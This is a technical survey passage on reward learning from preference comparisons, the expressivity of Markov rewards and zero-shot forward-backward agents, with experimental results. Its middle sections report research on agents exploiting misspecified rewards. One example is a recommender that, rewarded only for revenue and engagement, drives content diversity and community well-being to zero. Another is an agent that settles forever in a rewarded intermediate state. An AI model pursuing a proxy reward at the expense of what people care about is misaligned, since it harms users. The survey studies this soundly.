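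They conclude that richer features can hurt by exposing more cycles. In three sets of real preference data, the total loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. However, a reward need not depend on an added feature, so adding one cannot worsen the best possible fit. Any increase in total loss must come from limits on the reward or from its training. In the three-answer example, the best fit gives even odds to every pair with either set of features, so the total loss stays the same and part of it moves from the first term to the second.

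### The four rooms, with comparisons

The four-room example has no cycles and only one user, who wants the agent in room A or room B. The features are (1, 0) for room A, (0, 1) for B, (1, 1) for C and (0, 0) for D. Suppose each clip shows the agent in one room for one step, and the user always picks A or B over C or D. Under weights $(w_1, w_2)$, the reward for A minus the reward for D is $w_1$, and the reward for A minus the reward for C is $w_1 - (w_1 + w_2) = -w_2$. For B, the differences are $w_2$ with D and $-w_1$ with C.

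So every A–D answer pushes $w_1$ up, and every B–C answer pushes it down. If $n_{AD}$ is the number of A–D comparisons, and so on, the loss is lowest at

$$w_1 = \ln\frac{n_{AD}}{n_{BC}}, \qquad w_2 = \ln\frac{n_{BD}}{n_{AC}}$$

The user's answers are the same in every row of the following table. Only the mix of questions changes.

| Mix of questions | Weights | Fitted reward of A, B, C, D | Agent's choice |
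| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B meet D nine times as often as C | (2.20, 2.20) | 2.20, 2.20, 4.39, 0 | C, wrong |
| A and B meet C nine times as often as D | (−2.20, −2.20) | −2.20, −2.20, −4.39, 0 | D, wrong |
| All four pairs equally often | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | No preference |
| A meets C and D nine times as often as B does | (2.20, −2.20) | 2.20, −2.20, 0, 0 | A, right |

In the first row, most of the evidence shows that having one feature is better than having none. The fitted weights therefore give room C, which has both, the highest reward. This reward predicts 90% of the user's answers correctly, but it still sends the agent to room C, which she never chose.

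More data of the same kind does not help, because the weights depend only on the ratios, so ten million comparisons give the same $\ln 9$ as ten. The result also does not require the user to be perfectly consistent. If she answered with Bradley–Terry noise based on her true rewards of 1 and 0, the weights in the first row would shrink to about 0.78 each, and room C would still win. Adding comparisons between C and D, which she likes equally little, would also shrink the weights without changing the winner.

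In the last row, the agent behaves correctly for a poor reason. It goes to room A because the user answered more questions about A than about B. The fitted reward ranks B below everything else, even though she likes it just as much as A. Adding the product of the two features would again fix the problem, and the mix of questions would no longer matter as long as each kind appeared.

### The closest available reward

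The same thing happens whenever someone fits a restricted family of rewards to comparisons. For any pair, the expected loss is the unavoidable uncertainty in people's answers plus the KL divergence between the true and the predicted answer rates. Only the divergence depends on the reward. With unlimited data, the fit therefore converges to

$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{i,j} q_{ij}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p^*_{ij} \,\|\, p^r_{ij}\right)$$

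where $\mathcal{R}$ is the family of available rewards, $q_{ij}$ is the share of comparisons between items $i$ and $j$, and $p^*_{ij}$ and $p^r_{ij}$ are the true and predicted rates. If the true reward is in the family, every divergence can be zero and the shares don't matter, provided the pairs cover enough cases. Otherwise the shares decide which mistakes are cheap.

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) prove this in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* for direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way of fine-tuning language models without training a separate reward model. DPO takes the ratio of an answer's probability after fine-tuning to its probability before, and treats the logarithm of that ratio, multiplied by the penalty strength $\beta$, as the answer's reward. The model's parameters therefore limit which rewards it can express, much as a feature map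 does.

Their example has three answers with rewards of 2, 3 and 1, which the model initially gives with equal probability. Increasing the model's only adjustable parameter makes answer 1 more likely and answer 2 less likely. If nearly all the comparisons are between answers 1 and 3, fitting them increases the parameter, because answer 1 is better than answer 3. Answer 2, the best of the three, then becomes less likely, and the average reward falls below its starting value of 2. This happens with infinite, clean data when $\beta$ is large enough to keep the model near its starting point.

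Asking about every pair equally often does not solve the problem either. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) considers voters who each have their own reward, linear in a shared set of features. It proves that a linear Bradley–Terry model fitted to their pooled answers can rank option b above option a even when every voter prefers a and all pairs are compared equally often. The proof, as described in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), includes two options with almost identical features. Ranking that pair wrongly barely worsens the fit, so comparisons among other options determine the weights.

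The restriction to linear rewards causes this failure. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) notes that an unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit ranks options by their Borda count, which amounts to the average share of contests an option wins. Ge and colleagues point out that this rule respects unanimous preferences. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports a different way of fitting linear rewards that violates unanimity and majority preferences less often than the Bradley–Terry fit does. A better method of fitting rewards can make better use of the existing features, but it cannot add a missing feature.

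A single reward that represents people who disagree depends on the mix of questions, even if the reward is unrestricted. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) illustrates this with a survey question about how likely people are to consider an electric car. Moving a fifth of the sampling probability between the possible answers changed which answer ranked first. The paper shows that this dependence remains even with complete coverage and infinite data.

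### How much harm an omitted feature can do

The closest available reward may be nearly as good as the true one or much worse. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, proposed a measure of the exposure, which they call teaching risk. Suppose the true reward is $\phi(s)^\top w^*$, with $w^*$ scaled to length 1, and the learner observes only $A\phi(s)$. The matrix $A$ might, for instance, delete some of the features. The teaching risk is

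$$\rho = \max_{Av = 0,\; \|v\| \le 1} v^\top w^*$$

If $Av = 0$, the learner cannot detect a change of $v$ in the features. The teaching risk $\rho$ is the most that such a change of size 1 can alter the true reward. If the operator's reward is 0.8 times progress plus 0.6 times quietness, and the learner has no feature for quietness, the teaching risk is 0.6. If she cares only about quietness, it is 1.

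If two policies look the same to the learner, their true returns can differ by at most $\rho$ times the distance between their full successor features. Haug and colleagues extend this bound to policies that look only approximately the same.

In their example, a corridor has five cells with rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The learner can tell only whether it is in the middle cell. A teacher demonstrates the best policy, which walks to the right-hand end and stays near it, but a learner that imitates what it can see may walk to the left-hand end instead, since both policies look the same to it. The learner's worst-case result is better if the teacher demonstrates a mediocre policy that moves back and forth between the middle cell and its right-hand neighbour, because the mirror image of that policy loses less.

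This guarantee concerns imitation, and it assumes that the true reward is linear in some full set of features and that the learner reproduces the visible features of a good policy. An agent trained on comparisons instead maximizes a fitted reward, which may lead it to behave very differently from any clip the person judged. The bound can also be much too pessimistic. In experiments on 20-by-20 grids, learners with a fairly high teaching risk often performed well, especially when they discounted the future only slightly, because such learners need to locate only one rewarding place, even a distant one.

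Haug and colleagues also prove that if the teaching risk is above zero, a truly optimal policy looks suboptimal under every reward the learner can express. The proof requires the set of achievable successor features to have a smooth boundary. With finitely many states and actions, that set has flat sides and corners, and a policy at a corner can be optimal for many different rewards. The clock-face agent, for example, reached three o'clock optimally without being able to express that reward.

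*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies an agent that does pursue its incomplete reward as far as it can. In the model, a person wants more of each of $L$ attributes of the world, but the agent's reward includes fewer than $L$ of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, so reducing any of them frees resources for the others. An agent that maximizes its reward will then keep reducing the omitted attributes, since they use resources without adding to its reward. If it settles on a state of the world, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there.

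One of their examples is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100. Suppose the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with a utility of 16, and is rewarded only for revenue and engagement. If it raises those two equally and lowers the other two equally, utility peaks at 20 at (5, 5, 5, 5), then falls to 14.1, below the starting value, at about (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0). Utility falls no further because cutting an attribute below zero frees no more resources in this example.

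Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's general theorem shows that, under two conditions, utility eventually falls below any chosen level, whichever attributes the reward includes. Changing the world far enough in any direction must be either infeasible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. The theorem also assumes that the reward is fixed, that the agent optimizes it completely, and that attributes compete. Quietness and energy saving would not compete if soft footsteps saved energy, and a robot rewarded for saving energy would then become quieter without any feature for noise.

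The same paper describes ways to avoid this problem. If the agent holds the omitted attributes constant, increasing its reward can only do good, but it would need some way to keep track of attributes that its reward leaves out. A person can also replace the reward at regular intervals, each time including the attributes she currently cares about most. This guarantees improvement if the agent changes things slowly enough between updates and doesn't waste resources. If the agent might waste resources, it could do great damage for a tiny gain in reward before the next update, and the safest choice would be to switch it off at once.

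A small error in the reward does not guarantee a small loss. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that can earn a large reward $M$ by reaching a final goal, after which it spends a very long time in an ordinary state. On the way, it passes through an intermediate state that is worth nothing in itself. If the fitted reward gives that state $M/20$, the agent maximises that reward by staying there forever and collecting $M/20$ at every step. This is consistent with the error bound of $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which grows without limit as the agent gives more weight to future rewards ($\gamma \to 1$).

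### Rewards that comparisons cannot tell apart

Ambiguity can remain even when the features can express the goal. Suppose the robot's features are slowness and quietness, and the chosen clip always scored one unit higher on both. Either feature could then explain the operator's answers. The guarantee by Yang and colleagues weakens as the smallest eigenvalue of the comparison matrix falls, and here the eigenvalues are 2 and 0. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction that trades slowness against quietness, and the operator's answers contain no information about that trade-off.

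Better-chosen pairs would settle this case. Skalse and colleagues study what remains undetermined about the reward after every possible comparison, with unlimited data. If people answer exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, and compare fragments of any length, including a single step against an empty fragment, their answers determine the reward of every possible transition. Varying the length matters because adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't affect comparisons between clips of equal length.

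If people compare only complete runs from the start, the reward may still contain a term of the form $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where $\Phi$ assigns a number to each state. This is known as potential shaping. It pays the robot for moving to a state with a higher $\Phi$ and charges it for moving back. Over a whole run the payments cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\left(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

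If $\Phi$ is the same in all starting states, the term changes every run's total reward by the same amount, so comparisons of complete runs cannot reveal it. The term also leaves the optimal policies unchanged, so missing it does no harm.

Perfectly consistent answers reveal less about a person's rewards than noisy ones. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if someone prefers one outcome to another 73% of the time, their rewards differ by 1, but if they never make a mistake, we learn only the order. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 10 to one user and 0, 9 and 10 to another, so that both rank them identically. If the agent can either secure the middle outcome or take an even chance of the best and the worst, the gamble is worth 5 on average to both users, so the first wants it and the second does not. In an environment without chance, the agent would never face such a choice. Asking people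 to compare gambles would determine the reward except for potential shaping, its overall scale, and the value of transitions that the agent can never reach.

The extra information in noisy answers is reliable only to the extent that the assumption about the noise is accurate. Skalse and colleagues stress that their result depends on the exact form of the noise, and real people may not make mistakes at the assumed rate. An error in the reward's overall scale is harmless when the agent simply maximizes reward, but it matters for a language model trained with a KL penalty, because doubling the reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

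Comparisons contain no information about transitions that were impossible during training, so a reward can fit every answer and still assign those transitions any value. This ambiguity makes no difference during training, but it can cause harm if the robot moves to an environment where those transitions can happen. Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger result for data that reflects only the expected value of actions, as demonstrations do. If rewards can depend on the next state, such data leaves the reward for an action essentially unconstrained wherever the new environment responds differently to that action.

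A frozen feature map removes much of this freedom. If the operator has judged clips only on carpet, the weights fitted to her judgments also set the reward for walking on tiles. Using those weights on tiles assumes that her goal is linear in the features.

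## Behaviours the pretrained family leaves out

Even if the operator's comparisons identify exactly the reward she has in mind, a frozen agent may not have the best policy for it, because the agent offers only one policy for each task vector. Some goals also can't be expressed as any reward, however good the features are. Both limits are easier to see if we treat each policy as a point in space.

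### Policies as points in a polytope

Dividing an occupancy measure by the total discounted time gives the fraction of that time spent in each state. Under the thermostat's policy, the fractions are 0.729 inside the comfortable band and 0.271 outside. In an environment with $n$ states, each policy corresponds to a point with $n$ coordinates that add up to 1, and its return is proportional to $\sum_s \rho^\pi(s)\,r(s)$.

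An agent can also reach any point on the straight line between two policies. It could toss a weighted coin at the start of each run and follow one policy or the other throughout. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, describe a policy that reaches the same point without having to remember the toss. In each state, it follows the first policy with probability

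$$\lambda(s) = \frac{\lambda\,\rho_1(s)}{\lambda\,\rho_1(s) + (1-\lambda)\,\rho_2(s)}$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight of the coin. In states that the second policy seldom visits, the blend therefore acts mostly like the first.

The achievable points form a polytope, a solid with flat faces and a finite number of corners. Every corner has a deterministic policy, although some deterministic policies lie elsewhere. In the four-room example, the polytope is a tetrahedron with one corner for each room.

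Because the return is linear in the occupancy measure, it steadily rises, steadily falls or stays the same along any straight line through the polytope. For any reward that depends only on the state, at least one best policy therefore lies at a corner. Every corner is also the best point for some such reward.

Features reduce the number of corners an agent can optimize for. A policy's successor features are a weighted sum of its occupancy fractions, so $d$ features project the polytope onto $d$ dimensions, and a task vector can only select a point on the boundary of that projection. In the earlier maze example, the features are the coordinates $(x, y)$ and the projection is roughly the outline of the maze, so a policy that stops in the middle falls inside it and cannot be selected. On the clock face, the twelve policies that each stop at a different position project to the twelve corners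 of a regular polygon, so the agent can optimize for any of them.

### Skill discovery finds only some of the corners

Skill discovery is another way to pretrain an agent without reward. The algorithm trains a set of policies, called skills, so that an observer could tell from the states the agent visits which skill it is using. One common version maximises the mutual information between the state $s$ and the skill $z$:

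$$I(s;z) = \mathbb{E}_z\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\rho(s \mid z)\,\|\,\rho(s)\right)\right]$$

This is the average divergence of each skill's occupancy from the mean occupancy of all the skills, so training pushes the skills apart.

Eysenbach and colleagues analysed an idealised version in which the algorithm can choose any set of policies and any probabilities for them. They proved that every skill lies at a corner. If one did not, the algorithm could increase the average divergence by replacing it with a mixture of corners that has the same mean. Each skill is therefore the best policy for some reward.

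They then show that there are generally at most $|S|$ distinct skills, where $|S|$ is the number of states. At the optimum, all the skills in use have the same divergence from the mean, so each skill adds an equation. There are only $|S|$ unknowns, the mean's $|S|-1$ free coordinates and the shared divergence, so there can be more skills only if extra corners happen to lie at exactly the same divergence. Otherwise, allowing more skills only produces duplicates. In one of their three-state examples, the algorithm finds just two skills.

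The polytope can have as many as $|A|^{|S|}$ corners, where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $|S|$ is the number of states. With ten states and four actions, that limit is just over a million, compared with at most ten skills. Many environments have far fewer corners than the limit, but in general some rewards will have a best policy that is not among the skills. For those rewards, a user who tries every skill and keeps the best will get a worse result than the environment allows.

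Two obvious changes do not solve the problem. When Eysenbach and colleagues included actions in the mutual information, the skills in their example still covered only three of six corners. They also considered training one policy for each state-action pair, but in a small environment, none of those policies was optimal for a user who would be happy in either of two states. They left open how to find the smallest set of policies that covers every corner. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (2022) discusses using its algorithm for this, but that would require as many features as states.

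These theorems apply to skills trained by mutual information, not to behavioural foundation models, whose frozen policy families can be quite varied in practice. In *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity*, Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026) searched the 50-dimensional task-vector space of frozen agents for good policies that behave differently. They sorted the results into a grid of 2,500 cells by features such as which feet touch the ground. Across 18 tasks, their search found better collections than methods that searched over network weights directly. On the hardest tasks, where reward was sparse, the weight-search methods found almost nothing. However, the grid records only the kinds of variation its designers chose, and the result does not show what share of all the corners the family covers.

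### The average skill as a starting point

Eysenbach and colleagues also prove a result in favour of skill discovery. A user who is free to adapt the agent can begin from the average of the skills, which means choosing a skill at random and following it. They show that this is the best starting point against a worst-case reward:

$$\min_{\rho}\,\max_{r}\,\min_{\rho^*}\left[\max_{\rho^+}\mathbb{E}_{\rho^+}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\rho^*}[r] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho^*\,\|\,\rho)\right] = \max_{p(z)} I(s;z)$$

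The designer picks a starting occupancy $\rho$, an adversary picks a reward $r$, and the agent moves to a new occupancy $\rho^*$. The first two terms in the brackets are the agent's regret, meaning how far its return falls short of the best possible. The last term penalizes the distance from $\rho$ to $\rho^*$.

The adversary does the most damage by choosing a reward that favours the policy furthest from the starting point. The designer should therefore choose the starting point that makes the divergence to the furthest policy as small as possible. Maximising mutual information finds this point, because pushing the skills apart also moves their mean towards the most distant policies.

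The adaptation in this theorem is much easier than real training. It is one exact step of natural gradient descent on the occupancy measure, so the agent moves straight to a new distribution over states. The theorem leaves out how the agent would collect data, estimate where it spends its time or work out which network weights to change. A real agent can only adjust its weights and then see which states the new policy reaches. The theorem's starting point also minimises only the worst case, so another might do better on the goals people usually have. And since the adapted policy need not match any of the skills, the result gives no guarantee to a user who can only search a frozen set of them.

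### States and actions missing from the data

So far the polytope has been exact, but an agent trained offline has to infer it from recorded experience. To predict the long-run results of a policy, the algorithm must estimate the value of the action the policy would take next. If the data doesn't include that action in that state, the network has to extrapolate. Since the policy picks the action with the highest estimated value, it tends to pick actions whose values the network has overestimated.

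*Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* (2023) found that existing methods suffer from this error when the dataset is small or lacks variety. Such datasets are common outside the laboratory. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that real recordings usually come from controllers that were performing a task rather than exploring a wide range of behaviour.

Both works propose training the agent to give lower values to actions that are absent from the data. In the 2023 experiments, this improved the overall results and did no harm when the dataset was large and diverse. In some cases the agent beat one trained for the specific task with its rewards. But this method only stops the agent from trusting bad guesses, and cannot teach it what would happen if it took an action missing from the data.

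Missing states also affect the task vector, which the forward-backward method computes as an average over the training data. A state that never appears in that data contributes nothing to the vector, however much reward the user assigns to it. Comparing recorded clips does not help either, because none of them shows that state.

### Goals that no additive reward expresses

Suppose a user wants a robot to spend half its time in room A and half in room B, and the robot can move freely between them. If it spends a fraction $p$ of its time in room A, its average reward is

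$$p\,r_A + (1-p)\,r_B$$

The robot should always be in room A if $r_A$ is larger and always in room B if $r_B$ is larger. The even split is optimal only when the two rewards are equal, and then staying in room A is just as good. The split is the midpoint of an edge of the polytope, so any linear reward that is highest at that point is equally high along the whole edge. Extra features of the current state would not help, because they can only change the values of $r_A$ and $r_B$.

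A reward for changing rooms would make the robot alternate between them and split its time almost evenly. But it would give a low score to a robot that spent an hour in each room, even though the user would be just as happy with that. So a reward can sometimes produce acceptable behaviour even when it cannot rank behaviours as the user does.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied this limit for Markov rewards, which depend only on the current step. They considered three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies and a ranking of trajectories. For each kind, they proved that there are tasks no Markov reward can express.

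One example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the agent's position. All four directions are acceptable, but no reward makes those four policies better than all the others. A smaller example with two states and two actions in each shows why. Suppose the user wants the agent to choose a different action in each state. Two policies do this, and if both are optimal, both actions must be optimal in each state. Choosing the same action in both states is then optimal too.

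Abel and colleagues also give an efficient test for whether a suitable reward exists in a known, finite environment. The test takes the occupancy measures of the acceptable policies and of policies that differ from them by one action, then uses linear programming to look for a reward that separates the two groups. They ran this test on random tasks, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable reward, and the share of such tasks grew as the acceptable policies became less alike.

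Redefining the state can remove some of these failures. If the grid's state included the direction of the last move, a reward could penalise turning. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) cites work that resolves a similar counterexample by constructing a new state. A frozen agent would need retraining to use the new state, because its policy has no input for the extra information.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, look at goals that combine several rewards. They ask for a single reward that ranks all policies correctly, since real training seldom finds the very best one. They prove that such a reward exists only if the goal is equivalent to a weighted sum of the original rewards. Apart from degenerate cases, this rules out:

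- putting one reward strictly before another;
- improving whichever reward is lowest;
- counting how many rewards reach a threshold;
- maximising one reward once another is high enough.

The even split between rooms belongs to the second type, with time in each room as a separate reward.

Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for risk aversion. A cautious user might prefer a guaranteed return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists model such preferences by applying a concave function to the total return. Skalse and Abate show that no Markov reward can represent these preferences across all possible trajectories if the discount factor is at least 0.5, as it almost always is in practice. Intuitively, whether a gamble is worth taking depends on how much the agent has already earned, which the current state may not record. A designer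 may be able to build a suitable reward for a particular environment, but only with detailed knowledge of that environment.

Another kind of instruction concerns what the agent could do, such as "always be able to return to the start". Each environment has a reward equivalent to this instruction, but no single reward works in all environments. A reward fitted in one building could therefore steer the robot into a dead end in another.

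These results leave many goals unaffected. Skalse and Abate note that any single deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal under some reward. Difficulty arises when the user cares about a mixture, a total over time or the ranking of imperfect policies.

### Searching a family of random policies

Goals such as the even split can be written as a general utility, which is any function $f$ of the occupancy measure. *Variational Policy Gradient Method for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2020) explains that ordinary return is the special case where $f$ is linear. For the two rooms, $f = -(p - \tfrac12)^2$ is maximised only at the even split. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists other examples, including exploring widely, imitating a demonstrator and respecting safety limits. Standard dynamic programming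 does not work for these goals, but *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that other algorithms can solve them when the utility is concave and the constraints are convex.

A forward-backward agent may have no suitable policy for such a goal, because each of its policies takes the highest-valued action and may therefore be deterministic. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with one state and two actions. If the goal is to use both actions equally, the best policy has an entropy of $\log 2$, but every deterministic policy has an entropy of zero.

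The soft FB method adds a bonus for randomness during pretraining. The length of the task vector then controls how random the policy is. The policy is uniformly random at length zero and becomes deterministic as the length approaches 1.

In the ideal case, this family contains every policy that gives each action some probability. To see why, take any such policy $\pi$ and set the reward to $\log \pi(a \mid s)$. With the bonus included, another policy $\pi'$ scores

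$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi'(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\right)\right]$$

This is never above zero, and $\pi$ reaches zero. Mixing a little randomness into a policy that never uses some action gives a close approximation of it. Bagatella and colleagues conclude that, for any differentiable utility, the family contains a policy arbitrarily close to the best.

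Finding that policy requires a search. Bagatella and colleagues drew 1,024 task vectors, estimated the occupancy measure of each vector's policy, applied the utility to each estimate and kept the policy with the highest score, all without changing any network weights. They estimated occupancy either from the forward and backward networks or with a separate generative model trained on the same data.

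The first test of the method used a simple environment where the agent chooses a point on a plane and stays there. The table gives average scores over three training runs, using the separate model.

| Goal | Standard FB | Soft FB |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reward | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Reaching a target | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Imitating a deterministic agent | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Imitating a random agent | 0.77 | 0.83 |
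| Exploring | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| Obeying a constraint | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Robustness | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| Average | 0.68 | 0.89 |

The two methods did equally well on the first two goals, where a deterministic policy is enough, and the largest gains were in exploration and constraints. The constraint score is very uncertain (±0.52). Without the separate occupancy model, soft FB averaged only 0.63, below standard FB with the model, so a richer family is of limited use if the search cannot identify its good policies.

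Bagatella and colleagues then tested soft FB on three simulated bodies and a maze. It raised entropy by 5.0 to 9.0 when the goal was to spread out over states and actions together, and by 0.4 to 1.9 when only states counted. Most of the improvement therefore came from more varied actions. On ordinary tasks, soft FB matched standard FB when its randomness was low, and it did better on the four-legged robot.

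The guarantee would require a task vector with unlimited dimensions and a network able to represent any policy. The agents in these experiments chose actions from a Gaussian distribution, which has a single peak. On the plane, such an agent could not divide its choices between two distant points without also choosing points in between. Real families of this type will therefore also leave out some behaviours.

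### Could comparisons of whole runs express these goals?

A person who watches a whole run can see how the robot divided its time. Suppose she prefers a run split evenly between rooms A and B to one spent entirely in A, and also to one spent entirely in B. Her choices contain the information the learner needs. But if the learner scores a run by adding up a reward for each step, the even run always scores halfway between the other two. With equal numbers of both comparisons, the best fit gives the rooms equal rewards and predicts a 50% chance of either answer.

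The learner could instead score the run as a whole. If it has $p(1-p)$ as a feature, a positive weight on that feature explains all of her answers, and the Bradley–Terry fit is still convex. The obstacle is the assumption that people judge a run one transition at a time. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) note in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* that many reward-learning methods make this assumption by giving each transition its own score. They compared 17 ways of specifying goals and found none that was both highly expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques.

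Learners can also work out which parts of the history matter. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, trained reward models with a small memory that updates at each step. In one task, treasure had value only if the agent had already collected a key, but the state recorded only the agent's position. The models learned to track the key using only one score per run. Agents given the learned memory as an extra input performed as well as agents given the true hidden information, and sometimes better. However, the scores came from a program, and a numerical score contains more information than a choice between two runs.

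*RLAF* (2025) does use comparisons. A program picks the run that makes more progress through a sequence of subgoals, and the learner fits a reward to those choices. The method's guarantee applies to an agent whose state also includes its progress through the sequence. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) allows four answers to each comparison instead of two. The extra answers can capture goals with several objectives, but the fitting problem is no longer convex, so the learner may find a poor solution.

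Even if the learner has identified such a goal, a frozen agent may be unable to pursue it. Its policy takes only the current state as input, so its actions cannot depend on how long it has already spent in room A. A separate controller could track the time and switch from the task vector for room A to the one for room B halfway through. This would leave the pretrained weights unchanged, but someone would have to design or train the controller.

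Some goals cannot be judged from a single run. A user might want half of a fleet of robots in each of two rooms, and not mind which robot goes where. Each run shows a robot in just one room, so she has no reason to prefer one run to another. She would have to compare batches of runs, and the learner would have to fit a utility to the occupancy of each batch. Soft FB could then use that utility to search for a policy, but Bagatella and colleagues wrote all their utilities as formulas and did not try to learn any from human choices.

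## Experiments that compare searching a frozen model with fine-tuning it

A pretrained agent may do badly at a task because its task vector is poor, its features or policies don't suit the task, or its pretraining data lacks the relevant states. The score alone doesn't show which. An experiment can separate these causes only by changing one and holding the others fixed, and few experiments do this cleanly.

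### Frozen search and fine-tuning on the same comparisons

Yang and colleagues compared the two approaches on 16 tasks, four for each of four simulated bodies: Cheetah and Walker, which have two legs, the four-legged Quadruped, and PointMass, a point that moves through a maze of four rooms. For each body, they pretrained one forward-backward agent on 5,000 recorded runs of another agent that sought out unfamiliar states. For each task, a program compared 2,000 pairs of 200-step clips and marked the clip with more true reward as preferred. Frozen search used these labels only to fit a task vector, while fine-tuning continued training the whole agent for another million steps.

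In a separate set of control experiments, a frozen agent received the true reward for 10,000 recorded steps, so it did not have to infer the goal from comparisons. The fine-tuned agent received 2,000 comparisons between clips that also totaled 10,000 steps. The table gives average scores, where the maximum for a task is roughly 1,000.

| Body | Frozen, comparisons | Fine-tuned, comparisons | Frozen, true rewards (control) | Fine-tuned, comparisons (control) |
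| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheetah | 424 | 622 | 386 | 645 |
| Walker | 533 | 763 | 720 | 699 |
| Quadruped | 663 | 847 | 562 | 826 |
| PointMass | 69 | 571 | 399 | 501 |

The paper prints 344.7 as the frozen average for Cheetah, but its four task scores average 424.

Fine-tuning did better than frozen search on 15 of the 16 tasks. On Walker, though, most of the difference seems to come from the choice of task vector. With true rewards, the frozen agent averaged 720, slightly more than the fine-tuned agent in the control, so it already had good policies that the search using comparisons did not find.

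On Quadruped, by contrast, the frozen agent averaged only 562 even with true rewards, far below the fine-tuned agent's 826. The pretrained model can explain at most part of that gap, because frozen search with comparisons reached 663. True rewards remove any doubt about what the user wants, but the agent still has to turn them into a task vector, and the standard formula can do this badly. Comparisons also gave a higher score than true rewards on Cheetah, 424 against 386.

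In the maze, frozen search also did worse than some methods with no pretrained representation. One of these, OPRL, fits a reward model to comparisons and then trains a policy on it. OPRL averaged 338 on PointMass, compared with 69 for frozen search. OPRL could choose which pairs to ask about, but it learned from the same recordings, so missing data cannot explain most of the gap.

Missing data better explains the low scores for the goal in the bottom-right room, where frozen search scored 12 and fine-tuning scored 6. Yang and colleagues point out that the recorded runs cluster around the top-left room and seldom reach the opposite corner. The recordings still contain enough data for a partial solution, since the frozen agent with true rewards averaged 236 on this goal, with a standard deviation of 172 across five training runs.

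The comparisons probably also contributed to the poor result. If neither clip goes near the goal, a preference between them gives almost no information about where the goal is. This must have been common, because Yang and colleagues stopped allowing ties for PointMass after finding that even a tiny threshold would have turned most pairs into ties.

### What else fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning may improve the policy by specialising it to one task, even if the original features could already express the reward. During pretraining, one network has to serve every possible task vector, whereas fine-tuning spends a million steps on a single task. One could measure the effect of specialisation by fixing the features and the task vector and training only the policy and its value estimates, but Yang and colleagues do not report such a test.

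Their closest experiment used a variant that first fits an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model and then fine-tunes the agent with its rewards. The variant averaged 714 on Quadruped, compared with 663 for frozen search and 847 for the full method, which had half as many fine-tuning steps as the variant. So extra training on one task is not enough to produce the whole gain. But the variant also uses the comparisons differently, so it is hard to say how much specialisation contributes.

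The control also used 400 clips of 25 steps each, whereas the main experiment drew 200-step clips from all the recordings. When Yang and colleagues shortened the clips in the main experiment from 200 steps to 100, the fine-tuned Walker's score for doing flips rose from 606 to 806. The 21-point difference between 720 and 699 on Walker is therefore too small to show that either method is better.

The number of comparisons mattered less. On Quadruped, cutting comparisons from 2,000 to 200 lowered the fine-tuned agent's performance by only about 10%. The agent also still outperformed competing methods when the experimenters corrupted 20% of the answers.

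### Human judges

Yang and colleagues also used existing sets of human judgements, but only to test the fine-tuned agent. After training with 200 comparisons, a robot arm pressed a button successfully in 71% of attempts, about the same as the 70% achieved with LiRE, a method that learns a reward from ranked lists of clips.

The other tests used a simulated hand that turns a pen, with 100 comparisons for each of two sets of recordings. With recordings from people, the agent scored 70 and a competing method called DPPO scored 76. With recordings from a policy trained to copy people, the agent scored 89 and DPPO scored 75.

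These pen scores are weak evidence that the comparisons conveyed the goal. Yang and colleagues found that 60% of the human answers in the first set and 55% in the second contradicted the task's true reward, when random answers would contradict it about 50% of the time. They conclude that label quality was the main bottleneck. But for these tasks they had also trained the agent to imitate its recordings, which may explain much of its success. The judges may also have cared about something other than the official reward, such as how natural the movement looked, in which case the score measures the wrong goal.

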